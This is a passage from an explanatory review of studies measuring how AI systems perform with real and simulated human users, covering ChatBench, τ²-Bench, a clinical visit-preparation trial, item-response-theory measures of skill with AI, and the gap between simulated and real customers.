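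*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a chatbot that had minimal instructions with two versions of an agent that followed set steps to prepare people for a doctor's appointment. Google offered the study to 5,960 US adults through its Health App. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient than the chatbot's, and about as safe. People who used the agents were also more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask.

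The result suggests that an assistant can help more if it draws out what the user knows. But the study had no group without AI, and people answered the survey straight after the conversation, before they could know how useful it had been. None of these studies repeats Bean and colleagues' experiment with 2026 models, so they don't show whether the gap it found has closed.

### ChatBench: exam questions turned into conversations

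*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) more directly compares a model alone with a person using it. It uses 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. The main study recruited 650 people online and paid them a bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer.

Each person answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. For the questions with a chatbot, half the participants first tried each one alone, and half could use the chatbot immediately. The researchers also put every question to each model 50 times without a user.

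In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did significantly better than people alone but significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. Averaged over all subjects, GPT-4o alone beat Llama-3.1-8b alone by 25 percentage points. With users, its lead was only 9 points if people went straight to the chatbot and 5 if they tried the question first. A company might accept a loss of 5 points to get a smaller, cheaper model, but if it looked only at the benchmark, it would expect to lose 25.

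The model's accuracy on a question also only weakly predicted how well its users did on it, with a correlation of about 0.45. If users had simply received the model's usual answers, the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94.

One reason is that people usually did not use the chatbot the way benchmarks test it. Users entered nearly the exact question, got an answer and submitted it in only 34 percent of conversations. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36 percent of these conversations, a wrong answer in 21 percent and no clear answer in 43 percent. Users had often asked a related but different question, for instance by leaving out a needed number.

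This is the opposite of the medical trial, where more of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. A user can easily copy the one right answer to a multiple-choice question, whereas a patient has to choose among several plausible illnesses.

Users also corrected the models, sometimes reaching the right answer on questions that the models alone got right less than 10 percent of the time. In nearly half of these conversations the model had given the right answer, so the way the user asked probably helped. Overall, people who first tried a question alone corrected 54 percent of their mistakes with the chatbot's help and changed only 10 percent of their right answers to wrong ones.

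### Separating ability alone from ability with AI

ChatBench's averages don't show whether some people are better than others at working with a model. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, measure this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

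Riedl and Weidmann estimate two abilities for each person: θ for work alone and κ for work with AI. Suppose two people face a question of difficulty 1. The abilities in this example are invented:

| | θ | κ | Chance of success alone | Chance of success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1.5 | 50% | 62% |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | 27% | 73% |

Ann is better than Ben at solving the question alone but worse at solving it with the model, so a test without the model would rank them in the wrong order for a job that involves using AI. Because the method accounts for question difficulty, it can also compare people who answered different questions.

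Riedl and Weidmann applied the method to existing data from 667 people who had worked with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. The models and subjects match those in ChatBench, so the two studies may not be independent evidence. They found that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8b by 23. People with lower ability gained the most, though those with higher ability still did best overall.

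Riedl and Weidmann call these gains "synergy", but measure them against the person working alone, which is the first yardstick. The gains don't show that the teams beat GPT-4o.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that treating θ and κ as separate abilities improved the statistical model's predictions by about five standard errors, so skill with AI is more than general problem-solving skill. People who were better at inferring what others know did better with the AI, but no better alone. This fits the idea that a good user works out what information the model needs, though the study did not test whether training people in this skill would help.

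People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* argues that the extra information must have come from the interaction. Some people had a second try at the question, which may explain part of the improvement. The data cover only how people adapted to the models, which did not learn to adapt to each person.

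### When the user holds some of the controls

In these studies, the assistant only gives advice. Companies also use language models as agents that can change a booking or a customer's account. The benchmark τ-bench tests such agents in customer service for an airline and a shop, with another language model playing a customer who can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a phone company whose customers can also act.

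Suppose a customer abroad has no mobile data. This simplified task combines two faults of the kind the benchmark uses:

| Fault | Who can see it | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The phone is in airplane mode | Customer | Customer |
| Roaming is switched off for the line | Agent | Agent |

At first, the agent knows only that the customer's mobile data doesn't work. It asks the customer to look at the phone's status bar, learns that airplane mode is on and asks the customer to turn it off. The data still doesn't work, so the agent asks whether the customer is abroad, checks the account and switches on roaming. Software then tests whether the phone is connected. If the agent had switched on roaming without asking about the phone, it would have failed, even though it had done its own part correctly.

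Barres and colleagues combined simple faults into 2,285 tasks and used 114 of them. They ran these tasks with a customer and again without one, when the agent had a summary of the problem and controlled both the account and the phone. GPT-4.1 solved 52 percent of the tasks without a customer and 34 percent with one. o4-mini's score was 25 percentage points lower with a customer.

Because the faults are the same in both versions, most of the drop probably comes from having to work through a customer. Some of it may come from the lack of a written summary, which the agent got only when it worked alone. GPT-4.1 also played the customer, so the GPT-4.1 agent did much worse with a copy of itself than it did alone. The models in this study date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

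The benchmark describes one simulated customer as a patient 41-year-old office administrator and another as a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered and shares information only when asked. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. When the customer had no description, agents did about as badly as with the librarian or worse, so a generic user isn't necessarily easier to help.

*Collaborative Gym* (2024) tests agents on less structured work: planning a trip, analysing tables of data and writing the related-work section of a research paper. Users and agents can act without taking turns. One version uses simulated users and the other uses real people. For the second, the researchers looked for participants who currently needed this kind of work done or had relevant expertise. Participants worked with an agent built on GPT-4o and rated the result and their satisfaction from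 1 to 5.

A person planning their own holiday knows things that no task description contains, such as how much walking they will put up with. The agent has to find these out by asking, as it would in normal use. The drawback is that there is no answer key, and only the person who helped make the plan can fully judge it.

### Do simulated users predict real ones?

Simulated users make tests cheap and repeatable, as the human proxies did for Hanabi. Several studies have now compared them with people, and the assistants usually did better with the simulated users:

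| Study | What counts as success | With people | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | User names a relevant condition | At most 34.5% | 60.7% |
| Bean and colleagues | User chooses the right action | At most 44.2% | 57.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Agent completes the customer's request | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |

In the medical trial, GPT-4o played the patients, and its results varied far less than people's did. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right action in all ten attempts or in none. They also named relevant conditions most often in different scenarios than people did, so the simulation couldn't show which scenarios people would find difficult.

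In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so these results are more recent than those from the medical trial or ChatBench. The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people.

The simulated customers were easier to work with than people. They tended to give all their details at the start, while people might just say that they needed help with a return. GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its messages and people in 15 percent. People sent short messages much more often and were more likely to blame the agent when something went wrong. In Overcooked, a human proxy could make an inflexible agent look worse than it was, because the proxy didn't adapt as people do. These simulated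 customers can make an agent look better than it is, because they are more helpful than real ones.

More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers. When Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulations overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. They were least accurate for speakers of African American English and Indian English, so a developer who relied on them could miss problems that affect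 these users most.

Training on real conversations can make a simulator more accurate. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on part of the ChatBench data and tested it on questions it had not seen. The table shows how well each method predicted users' accuracy on a question:

| Prediction method | Correlation, users of GPT-4o | Correlation, users of Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no user | 0.49 | 0.61 |
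| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulated user was a worse predictor than the model alone. After training, it was the best of the three, but for Llama-3.1-8b its advantage over the model alone was small. The training and test data also came from the same study, so the simulator might do less well with other people or tasks.

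Even when real people test an assistant, the researcher has to decide what counts as success. Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had completed their task and compared their answers with τ-bench's automatic check of the company's database. Participants judged 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33 percent of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check is sometimes wrong, because some tasks in the benchmark contain errors and a request can have more than one acceptable solution. But a customer can also be satisfied because they believe a refund is on its way when the agent never entered it.
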